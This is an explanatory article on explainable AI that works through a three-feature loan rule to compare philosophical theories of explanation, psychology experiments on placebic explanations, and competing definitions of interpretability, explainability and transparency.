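# Taxonomies of explainable AI and the problem of defining explainability

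## Models, decisions and the demand for explanations

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is a field of research that develops ways to make the outputs and inner workings of AI systems understandable to people. The need is greatest where an output affects somebody's life, as in lending, hiring, medicine and criminal justice, and where the law may require an organisation to account for its decisions. Researchers use the word "explanation" for things that seem to have little in common: a simple model that imitates a complicated one, a score for each piece of the input, a statement of what would have changed the outcome, a map of a mechanism inside a network, and a paragraph that a system writes about its own answer. They have proposed many taxonomies to classify these explanations, including a much-cited one in *Explaining Explanations* (Gilpin, Bau and colleagues, 2018). They also disagree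 over what "explainable" and "interpretable" mean.

### Trained models and black boxes

Suppose a lender wants a computer to judge loan applications. It can gather records of past loans and run a program that searches them for patterns linking facts about the borrowers to how the loans turned out. Engineers call this search training, and it produces a trained model, a function that takes in facts about a new applicant and returns an output. Molnar's *Terminology* gives the usual names for the parts. A fact about the applicant, such as income, is a feature. The model learns to estimate the target, and each estimate is called a prediction even when it doesn't concern the future, as with a label on a photograph. The model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. A very simple credit model might add some number of points for each thousand dollars of income and subtract some number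 for each thousand of debt, and those two rates would be its parameters.

A neural network is a model that consists of layers of small computing units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by its own parameters, adds up the products, applies a simple fixed function to the sum and sends the result to the next layer. This is ordinary arithmetic, and anyone who has the file can look up every parameter. But such networks can be very large. ResNet, an image classifier that Gilpin and colleagues use as an example, has about 50 million learned parameters and performs about 10 billion arithmetic operations on a single picture. A person who did one operation per second would need more than 300 years to follow one classification. A list of all the parameters and operations would describe the network completely, as Gilpin and colleagues point out, but hardly anyone could learn from it why the network classified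 a particular picture as "wolf".

Researchers call such a model a black box, but the phrase covers two situations. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin separates models that are too complex for anyone to follow from models whose owners keep them secret, a distinction that appears in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026). COMPAS, a program that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, is secret, though its documentation suggests that it is not especially complex. A court order could make a secret model available for inspection, but it would do little to explain a large network, which is opaque even to its designers, as *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) emphasises.

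A model with a good record may still need inspection. The *Introduction* to Molnar's textbook on the subject gives examples. A model for detecting whales in sound recordings had learned to use artefacts in the audio files, and a classifier that told wolves from dogs relied on the snow in the background. Neither fault lowered the model's score on the test data, presumably because the test data had the same quirks.

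### The loan rule

A model simple enough to work through mentally is a good test case for ideas about explanation. In this example, a lender checks three yes-or-no features of each applicant: a steady job (J), low debt (D) and a guarantor (G), who promises to repay the loan if the applicant cannot. Each feature is recorded as 1 for yes and 0 for no. The lender approves the loan if (J and D) or G.

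| J: steady job | D: low debt | G: guarantor | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | refuse |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | approve |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | refuse |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | approve |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | refuse |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | approve |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | approve |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | approve |

Five of the eight cases end in approval. One applicant has a steady job, high debt and no guarantor (J=1, D=0, G=0). The lender refuses her, and she asks why.

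This model is simple and fully disclosed, but her question still has several answers. The lender could state the rule, point to her debt and missing guarantor, tell her what change would have led to approval, or try to work out how much each of the three features contributed to the refusal. A loan officer might defend the rule itself by saying that people in her position often fail to repay. All of these answers could be true, and she would learn something different from each.

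Part of the ambiguity is about what she wants explained, which philosophers call the explanandum. It might be this one refusal, the rule's behaviour over all eight cases, or a component such as the "J and D" clause. With a trained model, she might also want to know how the parameters got their values. The philosopher Anders Søgaard, whom *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* also discusses, therefore distinguishes opacity about why an input leads to an output from opacity about what training did.

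Even experienced data scientists also confuse the question "Why did the system deny me credit?" with "Why am I not credit-worthy?", according to Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2025) in *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*. The table above shows what the system did, but whether the applicant would have repaid depends on her and her circumstances. A model can predict repayment well from features that don't cause it.

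### Who asks, and what they want to know

People approach the same refusal with different purposes. Preece, Harborne and colleagues (2018), in *Stakeholders in Explainable AI*, draw on a list of six roles: creators of a system, its operators, people who make decisions based on its outputs, people subject to those decisions, people whose personal data was used to train it, and examiners such as auditors.

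The lender's developers mostly want to find faults, such as whether the model has picked up something like the snow behind the wolves, and to know which part of it to repair. A loan officer who sees only the output needs to judge whether to rely on it this time. In *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, Gunning and Aha list questions for such a user, including "When do you fail?" and "How do I correct an error?". The applicant wants to contest the decision or to get the loan next time. *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024) assigns these needs to "impacted groups". An auditor can infer little from one refusal, and so asks whether the refusals taken together break a rule against discrimination.

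Preece and colleagues connect these purposes with an old distinction in software engineering. Verification means checking whether the engineers built the system right, and validation means checking whether they built the right system. Developers and theorists lean towards verification, so they value techniques that expose a model's workings. Users and people concerned with ethics care more about what the system does, and an explanation constructed afterwards, without reference to the model's workings, may be enough for them. Preece and colleagues admit that they risk overgeneralising here.

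An explanation that suits one party can also harm another. Martens and colleagues imagine a bank that tells an applicant she would have received the loan with an income above $3,000. This gives her a target but reveals the bank's threshold. They also raise the opposite worry, an incomplete explanation in which a lender mentions income, job tenure and loan size but not that a male applicant would have got the loan.

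People do not always keep to the roles in the lists. *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (2025) discusses interviews in which Hoffman and colleagues found that people took up the viewpoints of different roles at different times, including roles that were not their own. This is a reason to classify people's questions instead of their roles. *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021) describes a bank of more than 50 questions in nine categories, which came out of interviews with 20 designers about 16 machine-learning applications.

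### Faithfulness and plausibility

Suppose the lender tells the refused applicant that it never lends to people with high debt. This explanation sounds sensible and fits her case, but it is false, since two rows of the table show approvals for people with high debt and a guarantor. If she believes it, she will not look for a guarantor.

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), a paper on natural language processing (NLP), provides two terms for describing this kind of failure. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's reasoning process, and plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. An explanation can have either property without the other. In the paper's example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and takes the explanation as a true account of how the model reached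 the prediction. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may then be the worst possible case, because it has legal consequences and gives the judge no reason to doubt it.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that asking people whether an explanation looks right does not help establish whether it shows how the model reached its output, since anyone who could tell would already understand the model and not need the explanation. They also reject measuring whether users do better work with the explanations, and invent a system to show why. It highlights random meaningful words in the text whenever the model is right, and random punctuation marks whenever the model is wrong. Users would trust the nicer-looking highlights and make better decisions, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its output.

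"Reasoning process" is hard to define, as the loan rule shows. One program might check for a guarantor first and look at job and debt only if there is none. Another might look up the applicant's row in the table. The programs agree in all eight cases, so a correct statement about who gets a loan is faithful to what both do, but "It checked for a guarantor first" is faithful only to how the first one works. Jacovi and Goldberg found that many existing tests depend on the assumption that two models reason alike exactly when their predictions agree. They state this assumption without defending it, and the two loan programs are a fairly clear counterexample if "reasoning" means the actual steps.

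They also want researchers to measure faithfulness in degrees. An explanation simplifies, so it will depart from the model on some inputs, and a determined critic can nearly always find one. This argument is persuasive for a network as large as ResNet. It does not apply to the loan rule, but only because the whole rule can be stated in a line. Six years later, researchers still have no agreed measure of faithfulness. They rely on indirect tests that make different assumptions, and the conclusions can vary across tasks and models, according to the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026).

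### From printed rules to the DARPA programme

The demand for explanations predates today's neural networks. In the 1970s a Stanford group built MYCIN, an expert system (a program that applies rules taken from human specialists) that advised physicians on infections. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a retrospective by MYCIN's makers, describes how Edward Shortliffe added a debugging command, RULE, which displayed the rule behind the program's current question. By 1973 the program could print that rule in English. Randall Davis then replaced RULE with WHY, which a physician could repeat to trace the reasoning from the current question up to the program's overall goal, and added HOW to follow the other branches of the reasoning down. The question "Why?" was already ambiguous. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, describes how MYCIN printed its interpretation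 of the question before answering, and MYCIN's makers later collected simple questions that could mean four or five different things. In *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, Clancey describes a deeper gap he found when he tried to teach medical students from the rules. One rule advised against tetracycline for children under eight, but the program didn't contain the reason, which is that the drug settles in developing bones and permanently blackens the teeth.

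Later researchers rebuilt such knowledge bases to make the reasoning more recognisable to experts, but Preece and colleagues note that the boom in expert systems was effectively over by then. Machine learning replaced them, and neural networks don't contain English rules that can be printed as an explanation. Van Lent and colleagues first used the abbreviation XAI in 2004, according to *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021). The term became popular through DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, which launched a four-year programme under that name in May 2017. Eleven teams worked on techniques and interfaces, and another studied the psychology of explanation. Gunning and Aha write that the programme was meant to help end users, such as an intelligence analyst deciding whether to act on a system's recommendation. The programme probably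 amplified a rise in interest that had already begun. Molnar dates the field's explosion to around 2015, although Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, counted publications and saw interest spread through the research community only from 2017.

### What a taxonomy is for

DARPA divided the work into three strategies. Researchers could alter deep networks so that they learn more explainable features, train models with a more structured form from the start, or experiment on a finished model from outside and infer a simpler, approximate one. These strategies form a small taxonomy, intended to organise a portfolio of projects and show future engineers their options.

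Other authors have classified methods for different reasons. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues arranged about 400 contributions to give newcomers a reference work. Molnar offers readers a "map" on which to place each method they meet. Gilpin and colleagues, more ambitiously, complained that nobody had standardised explanations or assessed them systematically, and hoped that shared definitions and categories would be a start.

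A classification is most useful for assessing explanations, because two explanations can be compared fairly only if they explain the same thing. Suppose one method gives the refused applicant's debt a high score and another prints the loan rule in full. Ranking them by accuracy alone would be a mistake, since the score concerns her case and the rule covers all eight cases. With a taxonomy that separates the two, an evaluator can see which tests apply to each, and the applicant can see which explanation to ask for.

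## What counts as an explanation in philosophy and psychology

The refused applicant could get several true answers to her question, and philosophers of science have argued since the 1940s over what makes a true answer an explanation. Most of their examples come from physics and medicine, but their theories apply to her refusal with little adjustment. Psychologists have instead studied what people ask for and accept when they want an explanation. XAI researchers draw on both literatures but have not always read the psychology closely.

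### Derivation from laws

In *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*, Hempel and Oppenheim (1948) treated an explanation as a deductive argument. Its conclusion, which they called the explanandum, is a sentence describing the phenomenon, not the phenomenon itself. Its premises, which they called the explanans, state general laws and the particular conditions that held at the time. The conclusion must follow logically from the premises, the derivation must need at least one law, and the premises must be testable and true. In their first example, someone plunges a mercury thermometer into hot water, and the column drops briefly before it rises. Both movements follow from the laws of heat conduction and thermal expansion, given that the tube is glass with mercury inside. The glass warms and expands first, making more room for the mercury, which then expands more than the glass did.

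The refusal fits this pattern:

- Law: the lender approves an application if (J and D) or G, and otherwise refuses it.
- Conditions: J=1, D=0, G=0.
- Conclusion: the lender refuses the application.

A lender's policy is a law only in a loose sense. Hempel wanted to separate laws from accidental truths, such as the fact that every member of a certain school board is bald, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation*, he never found a satisfactory criterion. The loan rule falls between the two. It applies to future applicants, so it isn't an accident, but the lender could repeal it at any time.

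Hempel and Oppenheim also thought that explanation and prediction have the same logical form. Anyone who had the premises in advance could have predicted the refusal. By this standard "the car overturned because a tyre blew out" is incomplete, since nobody could have predicted the accident from the blowout alone.

The best-known counterexample concerns a flagpole. Given the height of the pole, the angle of the sun and the fact that light travels in straight lines, one can deduce the length of the shadow. One can also reverse the deduction and get the height from the length of the shadow. Both arguments meet Hempel's conditions, but the shadow doesn't explain why the pole is that tall. The same problem arises with the loan rule. An auditor who knows the rule, and knows that the lender refused an applicant with a steady job, can validly deduce that her debt is high, but the refusal doesn't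 explain why she is in debt.

The philosopher Wesley Salmon gave another counterexample, in which one premise is irrelevant. All men who regularly take birth control pills fail to get pregnant, and John Jones takes them, so he fails to get pregnant. Similarly, the lender refuses everyone who has a steady job, high debt and no guarantor. The applicant's rejection follows from that generalisation, although her job did not contribute to the lender's decision. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one obvious diagnosis is that the arguments in these counterexamples fail to cite causes. Hempel's followers would not find this very illuminating without an account of what causes are.

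### Interventions

For the philosopher James Woodward, explaining an outcome means showing how it would have been different under interventions on the things it depends on. An intervention changes one factor in such a way that any effect on the outcome has to come through that factor. Sawing a metre off the flagpole would shorten its shadow, but shortening the shadow by building up the ground where it falls would leave the pole unchanged.

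Changing only D to 1 would get the applicant approved, and so would changing only G to 1. Changing only J to 0 would still leave her refused. Her debt and her lack of a guarantor therefore explain the refusal and her job does not, a distinction that Hempel's conditions missed. Changing only one factor matters more outside the table, where one change can cause another. Suppose she sells her car to pay off her debt, can no longer get to work and loses her job. The lender would refuse her again (J=0, D=1, G=0), but this would not show that debt is irrelevant, because the sale changed both her debt and her job.

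Woodward holds that a generalisation can explain without being a law, if it continues to hold under some range of interventions. The lender's policy does so for as long as it is in force. Hitchcock and Woodward build their account of explanatory depth on the same idea. They count a generalisation as deeper if it can be used to answer more questions about what would have happened had things been different. The applicant can use the generalisation "Among people with a steady job and no guarantor, the lender approves those with low debt" to work out what paying off her debt would do. The full rule is deeper because she can also use it to work out what would happen if she had a guarantor or had no job.

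### Why-questions and their contrasts

Van Fraassen (1980), in *The Pragmatic Theory of Explanation*, starts from the question. An explanation is an answer to a why-question, and the same words can express different why-questions in different contexts. He identifies such a question with three things:

- a topic, which is the fact that the questioner asks about;
- a contrast-class, which is a set of alternatives that includes the topic;
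- a relevance relation, which determines what sort of reason the questioner wants.

A direct answer has the form "the topic, in contrast to the other members of the class, because A". It is true if the topic and A are both true, the other members of the class are false, and A is a reason of the requested sort.

If the applicant asks why the lender refused her and not her neighbour, who has a steady job, low debt and no guarantor, the answer is her debt. If she compares herself with a cousin who has a steady job, high debt and a guarantor, the answer is that she has no guarantor. Her debt can't explain this difference, because the cousin has the same debt. If she asks why the lender refused her and not a stranger whom the lender also refused, the question has no answer, because it wrongly assumes that the stranger got the loan.

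The relevance relation explains another ambiguity. Someone who asks "Why does the blood circulate?" may want a mechanism (the heart pumps it) or a function (it carries oxygen to the tissues). Similarly, someone who asks "Why did the lender refuse me?" may want to know how the rule produced a refusal or why the lender has such a rule.

Van Fraassen thinks this dependence on context also accounts for the flagpole, and he illustrates it with a story. A chevalier has a tower whose shadow reaches his terrace every evening. He tells his guest that he chose its height to commemorate Marie Antoinette. A housemaid tells the guest that the chevalier killed a servant he loved, and built the tower high enough for its shadow to cover the terrace where he had first declared his love. In her version, the length of the shadow explains the height of the tower. A defender of causal accounts can reply that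 the chevalier's wish for the shadow, which came before the tower, explains its height. On either view, the story is relevant to lending, because a lender might have chosen its debt threshold to keep out a particular group, and then the refusals it wanted would explain the rule.

Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon objected in 1987 that van Fraassen puts too few limits on the relevance relation, so that almost anything could explain almost anything. If the applicant wants astrological reasons, her date of birth is a relevant answer. Van Fraassen has separate standards for whether an answer is good. It should be probable given what the parties already accept, it should favour the topic over the alternatives, and no better answer should make it irrelevant. His example of the last standard is a university that admitted a smaller share of women than of men, although each department admitted both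 at about the same rate, because women applied more often to the departments that rejected more of their applicants. "Janet applied in history" is then a better explanation of her rejection than "Janet is a woman". By these standards an astrological answer is a poor one if the parties don't believe in astrology, but van Fraassen says he has less confidence in the standards than in the rest of the theory.

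The three accounts disagree about short answers that a lender might send. "Your debt is high" fails Hempel's test because it contains no law and some people with high debt get loans. It passes Woodward's test, since changing the debt would have changed the decision, though it leaves out the guarantor. Van Fraassen would accept it as an answer to an applicant comparing herself with the neighbour, but not to one comparing herself with the cousin. "People in your position often fail to repay" doesn't imply a refusal without a further premise about how the lender uses such information. Under Woodward's test, it doesn't explain why the fixed rule refused her application, although it may explain why the lender adopted the rule. Van Fraassen would accept it if she was asking about the lender's motive.

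### What people want from an explanation

The psychologists' evidence reached XAI mainly through a long review by the computer scientist Tim Miller, *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, which circulated from 2017. Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019) summarise much of the review in *Explaining Explanations in AI*. Miller found that everyday explanations are contrastive. People ask why one thing happened instead of another, often because they expected the other. This is close to van Fraassen's view, but Miller's claim is about human preferences and is based on experiments. The philosophical claim remains in dispute. David-Hillel Ruben doubts that all causal explanations are contrastive, and thinks traditional theories could account for them even if they were.

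Explanations are also selective. A complete list of the causes of the refusal would include the applicant's decision to apply and the whole history of her debt. People instead pick one or two causes and leave out whatever the listener already believes or would find irrelevant. Finally, explanations are social. The explainer adapts them to the listener, who can ask again or argue.

Miller also concluded that probabilities matter less to people than causes. A statistical generalisation usually leaves them unsatisfied unless something explains the generalisation itself. In the loan table, three of the four cases without a guarantor end in refusal, so the lender could tell the applicant that most such cases fail. Hempel later allowed statistical explanations like this if they made the outcome highly probable. Most applicants would probably still want to know what caused their own refusal.

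These findings describe what people prefer, and a lender can exploit those preferences. Every explainer has to select what to include, and Mittelstadt and colleagues warn that a malicious one can do so in a way that discourages people from contesting a decision. They cite experiments by Tania Lombrozo in which the type of explanation changed how much importance people gave to particular features.

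### The photocopier experiment

If people are easy to satisfy, their satisfaction is poor evidence that an explanation is good. XAI authors often support this worry with an experiment from the 1970s. *"Explanation" is Not a Technical Term* (Gilpin, Paley and colleagues, 2022) cites it as showing that people are satisfied with empty information if it has the syntax of an explanation.

Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978), in *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action*, studied 120 adults at a university photocopier in New York. Just before each person put money in the machine, an experimenter asked to use it first, for either 5 or 20 pages. The experimenter gave some people no reason, others an empty reason ("because I have to make copies"), and others a real one ("because I'm in a rush"). Langer and colleagues counted the favour as small if the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than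 the other person, and large if more.

| Request | Agreed, small favour | Agreed, large favour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No reason | 9 of 15 (60%) | 6 of 25 (24%) |
| Empty reason | 14 of 15 (93%) | 6 of 25 (24%) |
| Real reason | 15 of 16 (94%) | 10 of 24 (42%) |

The empty reason worked as well as the real one for small favours but had no effect for large ones, as Langer and colleagues had predicted. They thought that people follow a habitual script, in which they agree to a favour if given a reason, until the request is demanding enough to make them think. A refused loan is much more like the 20-page request than the 5-page one, so the experiment gives little support to the idea that an empty explanation would satisfy the applicant. The researchers also measured whether people gave way at a photocopier and did not ask them whether they were satisfied.

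The samples are also small, as the statistician Andrew Gelman discusses in *mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness* (2024). With both sizes of favour pooled, 37.5% of people agreed without a reason, 50% with the empty reason and 62.5% with the real one. The gap between the first two is 12.5 percentage points with a standard error of about 11, which is compatible with no effect. For small favours alone the gap is 33 points with a standard error of 14, but Gelman points out that the researchers could have made many such comparisons. The evidence that the effect depends on the size of the favour is also weak, since the difference between the effects for small and large favours is 33 points with a standard error of 19.

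Valerie Folkes's *Mindlessness or mindfulness* (1984) reported three partial replications of the photocopier experiment, with different wording and 220 people in total. They did not reproduce the original result. Fewer people agreed when the reason was something the asker could control ("because I don't want to wait") than when it was not ("because I feel really sick"), so they were apparently listening to the content. Langer and colleagues replied that people are sometimes mindful and sometimes not. That is a reasonable reading of Langer and colleagues' own data, and much weaker than the lesson that Gilpin, Paley and colleagues draw.

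Experiments with computers are better evidence about XAI. Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, chose a low-stakes task to match the small favour. Thirty people used a mock nutrition app to plan meals for an imagined mother. Ten saw real explanations, ten saw none, and ten saw empty ones, such as that the app needed the mother's details because the algorithm required them. The group with empty explanations gave trust ratings similar to those of the group with real ones, and mostly higher than those of the group with none. The app also recommended a salad, although the mother disliked salad. Four people in each group with explanations chose it, and nobody did in the group without. Groups of ten are too small to establish that empty and real explanations work equally well, and all the participants had a background in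 IT.

Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, ran a larger study, with 189 people who had to choose the best age for hypothetical Americans to start claiming Social Security. After each practice problem, one group read an empty explanation, for example that filing at 70 brings this person the most benefits in the long run. Another group read a useful one, for example that this person will live long and so should file later to get higher monthly payments. A third group read no explanation. On a later test without help, the average error was 2.52 years for people who had read useful explanations, 3.05 for empty ones and 2.87 for none. Only the useful explanations improved results compared with no explanation, and the improvement was statistically significant for the bonuses people earned but not for their errors. Yet both groups with explanations were about equally satisfied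 with the AI agent.

This supports Jacovi and Goldberg's refusal to treat people's approval as a test of an explanation. But the group with empty explanations was not significantly more satisfied with the practice session than the group with none, so the result does not show that having any explanation at all makes people more satisfied. Two other studies also count against a general effect. Shymanski and colleagues describe a study by Bingjie Liu in which empty explanations raised trust when people thought they came from a human, but not when people thought they came from a machine. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues gave people plausible but unfaithful explanations of an AI's guesses about which Eurovision songs had won. Fewer of these people followed the AI than in the group without explanations.

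### Scientific models and useful simplifications

Much of XAI does not produce the kind of explanation that Miller's subjects or the applicant would ask for. According to Mittelstadt and colleagues, most researchers in the field fit a simple function to a complicated model and call the function an explanation. Their paper compares this to Newtonian physics, which is good enough for most engineering but fails at very large and very small scales. The simple function is more of a "do it yourself kit" for explanations. An expert can use it to work out what would happen if the input were different, within the domain where it is accurate. The applicant, who asked why she was refused and not approved, would have to work out the answer herself.

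She would also need to know where the approximation stops working. Making it simpler means covering a smaller domain or losing accuracy there, and researchers' choice of domain can change the result. For example, to measure how much a region of a photograph matters, they have to replace it with something. Replacing it with grey makes regions that were already grey appear to have no effect, while blurring it makes only fine texture seem to matter. Mittelstadt and colleagues prefer methods that return a contrast directly, by finding a similar input that would have received a different output. This avoids relying on an inaccurate approximation, but the person may not care about that particular contrast.

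In *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* (2022), the philosopher Will Fleisher defends the use of approximations to explain AI models. He responds to the objection that a stand-in model works differently from the original and so can only rationalise the original's outputs. Fleisher argues that science is full of idealisations, models that misrepresent their subject on purpose and still help people understand it. For example, physicists treat the molecules of a gas as points that exert no forces on one another, which is false but makes it easier to see how pressure depends on temperature and volume. By the same reasoning, a simplified account of a neural network could give real understanding of it.

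Mittelstadt and colleagues would accept this for experts who know the limits of a model. Their objection is that lay people usually don't know them, and that XAI researchers had generally avoided testing their approximations or describing the domains in which they hold. The loan rule shows how much this matters. Consider two simplifications of it:

- Approve people with a guarantor and refuse everyone else.
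- Approve people with low debt or a guarantor and refuse everyone else.

Both simplifications agree with the lender in seven of the eight cases, and both correctly predict the applicant's refusal. The first is wrong for people with a steady job, low debt and no guarantor. She would join this group by paying off her debt, so the first simplification would lead her to think that paying it off was pointless. The second is wrong only for people with low debt, no job and no guarantor, so it correctly predicts what would happen if she paid off her debt or found a guarantor. Because the two are equally accurate over the whole table, their accuracy would not help her choose between them. But the second is exactly right for everyone with a steady job, and if the lender told her that, she could safely rely on it for as long as she kept hers.

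## Interpretability, explainability and transparency

If the lender assured the refused applicant that its model is interpretable, explainable or transparent, she would learn little, because researchers haven't agreed on what these words mean. Yves Kodratoff, a French machine-learning researcher, made this complaint in 1994, when he was also lecturing on industrial applications under the title *The Comprehensibility Manifesto*. As Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim recount in *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (2019), he called the notion of comprehensibility ill-defined and asked universities and industry to find objective definitions. He also proclaimed a hunt for "probably approximate comprehensible learning", a pun on "probably approximately correct" learning. The latter is an exactly defined mathematical theory of when a program can learn from examples.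 Fürnkranz and colleagues add that not much had changed in the 25 years since.

### What the definitions describe

Interpretability and related terms are hard to define partly because authors apply them to different things. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) raises the question of whether interpretability applies to a model's features, its parameters, the whole model or the algorithm that trained it. Other authors apply it to an explanation, or to a relation between a system and a person.

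In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) adapted a dictionary entry to define interpretability as the ability to explain something to a human or put it "in understandable terms". They don't define explanation, and admit that a formal definition "remains elusive". They wanted to replace the usual standard, "you'll know it when you see it", with experiments. In one type of experiment, people see an explanation and an input and have to predict the model's output. Since the definition mentions a human, the same model could be interpretable to a loan officer and not to an applicant. It is less clear whether the ability belongs to the model or to the people who present it.

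Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, defines interpretability by the model's form. An interpretable model obeys constraints that make it useful to someone or keep it consistent with what people know about the subject. A lender might require, for example, that the estimated risk never falls as debt rises. The right constraints differ between domains, so Rudin thinks there can't be an all-purpose definition of interpretability. She says researchers commonly use "explanation" to mean a second model that is supposed to reproduce most of a black box's behaviour.

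Barredo Arrieta and colleagues describe interpretability as a passive characteristic of a model, the level at which it makes sense to an observer. Explainability is active and covers anything a model does to clarify its workings. Their final definition describes an explainable AI as one that, given an audience, produces details or reasons that make its functioning clear or easy to understand. But they don't keep to the distinction between passive and active. Shortly after calling interpretability passive, they define it as the ability to explain, which sounds active.

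*XAI Handbook* (Palacio, Lucieri and colleagues, 2021) defines an explanation as the process of describing facts in a way that helps a person understand something related to them, and an interpretation as the assignment of meaning to the result. Neither term describes a model. The facts should be beyond dispute, like the values of a network's parameters. For example, a program might measure how strongly each pixel of a photograph affects a network's output, and colour the photograph accordingly. This is an explanation, and "the network recognised the chicken by its beak" is an interpretation of it. Palacio and colleagues complain that most researchers develop methods for producing explanations and neglect the interpretation.

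Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, separates making sense of something from conveying it, a distinction from knowledge management, which calls the two "sense-reading" and "sense-giving". Interpretability is the degree to which an observer can get a meaningful understanding from something. Explainability is the capacity to construct and communicate an account meant to make an outcome understandable. If an analyst studies a lender's model and writes a letter explaining its decision to an applicant, the analyst has to interpret the model and the applicant has to interpret the letter. The applicant may misread it because she has different background knowledge.

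In *A global taxonomy of interpretable AI*, Graziani, Dutkiewicz and colleagues (2022) borrowed an idea from mathematical logic, in which one theory interprets another if every theorem remains valid in translation. They call an AI system interpretable if its working principles and outcomes can be translated into language people understand without affecting the system's validity.

Gilpin and colleagues treat interpretability mainly as a quality of explanations. An interpretable description is simple enough for a person to understand and uses vocabulary meaningful to that person. An explainable model's explanations must also be complete (roughly, accurate enough to anticipate its behaviour), and the model should be able to answer relevant questions and be audited.

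| Source | Interpretability or interpretation | Explainability or explanation | What the words describe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Doshi-Velez and Kim | Ability to explain or present in understandable terms | No formal definition | A relation between a system and a person |
| Gilpin and colleagues | Understandable description of a system's internals | Interpretability plus completeness | Explanations, and the models that supply them |
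| Rudin | Useful or domain-based constraints on a model's form | A second model that imitates a black box | A model |
| Barredo Arrieta and colleagues | How far a model makes sense to an observer | Details or reasons that make its functioning clear to an audience | A model, in relation to an audience |
| Palacio and colleagues | Assigning meaning to an explanation | Describing facts so as to help a person understand | Two activities |
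| Graziani and colleagues | Possibility of a translation that preserves validity | The branch of research that generates explanations | A system |
| Zhong | How much an observer can understand | Capacity to construct and convey an account | Relations between people and a model, output or account |

"Transparency" is also ambiguous, because something can be open to inspection without being understandable. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues call a model transparent if it is understandable by itself. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, require its internal logic to be both fully visible and comprehensible, so that an observer can trace the path from any input to the output. According to Graziani and colleagues, transparency in EU legislation means providing meaningful information about a system's logic, while developers think of taking its mechanics apart and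 simulating them. In their car analogy, developers think of how the pistons drive the engine, and legislators think of what the driver knows about starting, stopping and steering. A good summary of what a large network takes into account might satisfy the legislators but fall far short of what the developers mean.

### Three positions on how the words are related

Zhong finds three positions in the literature. Some researchers think that interpretability makes explainability possible, some think that explainable models are always interpretable but not the reverse, and some use the two words as synonyms.

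The view that interpretability makes explainability possible includes the claim that nobody can explain a model without being able to follow how it works. Anyone who believes this has to deny that a simple stand-in for a black box explains it. Rudin accepts this consequence and would call stand-ins "summaries of predictions" or "trends" instead of explanations. She argues that a completely faithful stand-in would equal the original, so nobody would need the black box.

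The other claim is that a model whose workings people can follow explains its outputs by default. This implies that the applicant had her explanation as soon as the lender showed her the rule. That is plausible for a rule with three features, but she would still have to work out for herself why her cousin got a loan and she didn't. Zhong argues that even an inherently interpretable model needs someone to pick out and communicate the part that answers the question.

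Gilpin and colleagues hold that explainable models are interpretable by default, but that the reverse is not always true. Zhong presents this as the opposite of the first position. It contradicts the claim that interpretable models explain themselves, but agrees with the claim that nobody can explain a model without interpretability. The disagreement is over whether people can have an understandable description of a model and still lack an explanation. Gilpin and colleagues think they can, because the description may be too inaccurate or leave out too much. This commits them to calling a model unexplainable if the only accurate account of it is too complicated to follow, and to calling some models interpretable based on a poor description.

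Barredo Arrieta and colleagues hold that interpretability comes from a model's design, while post hoc techniques can make a non-interpretable model explainable. On this view, a neural network with a good surrogate model could be explainable without being interpretable, which Gilpin and colleagues rule out. Much of this disagreement is about terminology, because Gilpin and colleagues would count an understandable description of the network, even a post hoc one, towards its interpretability.

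Researchers who treat the words as synonyms avoid such disputes. Tim Miller, for example, defines both as the degree to which an observer can understand the cause of a decision. But these researchers need other terms to distinguish a model that people can follow from a black box that comes with explanations. "Interpretable by design" and "post hoc" serve this purpose as long as authors use them consistently. If a salesman drops the qualifier and offers the lender an "interpretable model", the lender can't tell whether it is a three-line rule or an enormous network with a chart of important features.

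### How researchers use the words

Graziani and colleagues name six papers that equate "interpretable" and "explainable" and eight that distinguish them. They say their collection of definitions isn't exhaustive, so the counts are weak evidence about the field. Even experts find it difficult to sort the papers. In one passage Graziani and colleagues place *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* among papers that use the words interchangeably, and in another among those that distinguish them. Zhong lists Barredo Arrieta and colleagues as using the words interchangeably, although they complain about this "misuse". *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a survey by specialists, warns that papers with "explainability" in the title are sometimes about interpretability and vice versa, which makes the literature very difficult to follow "even for us".

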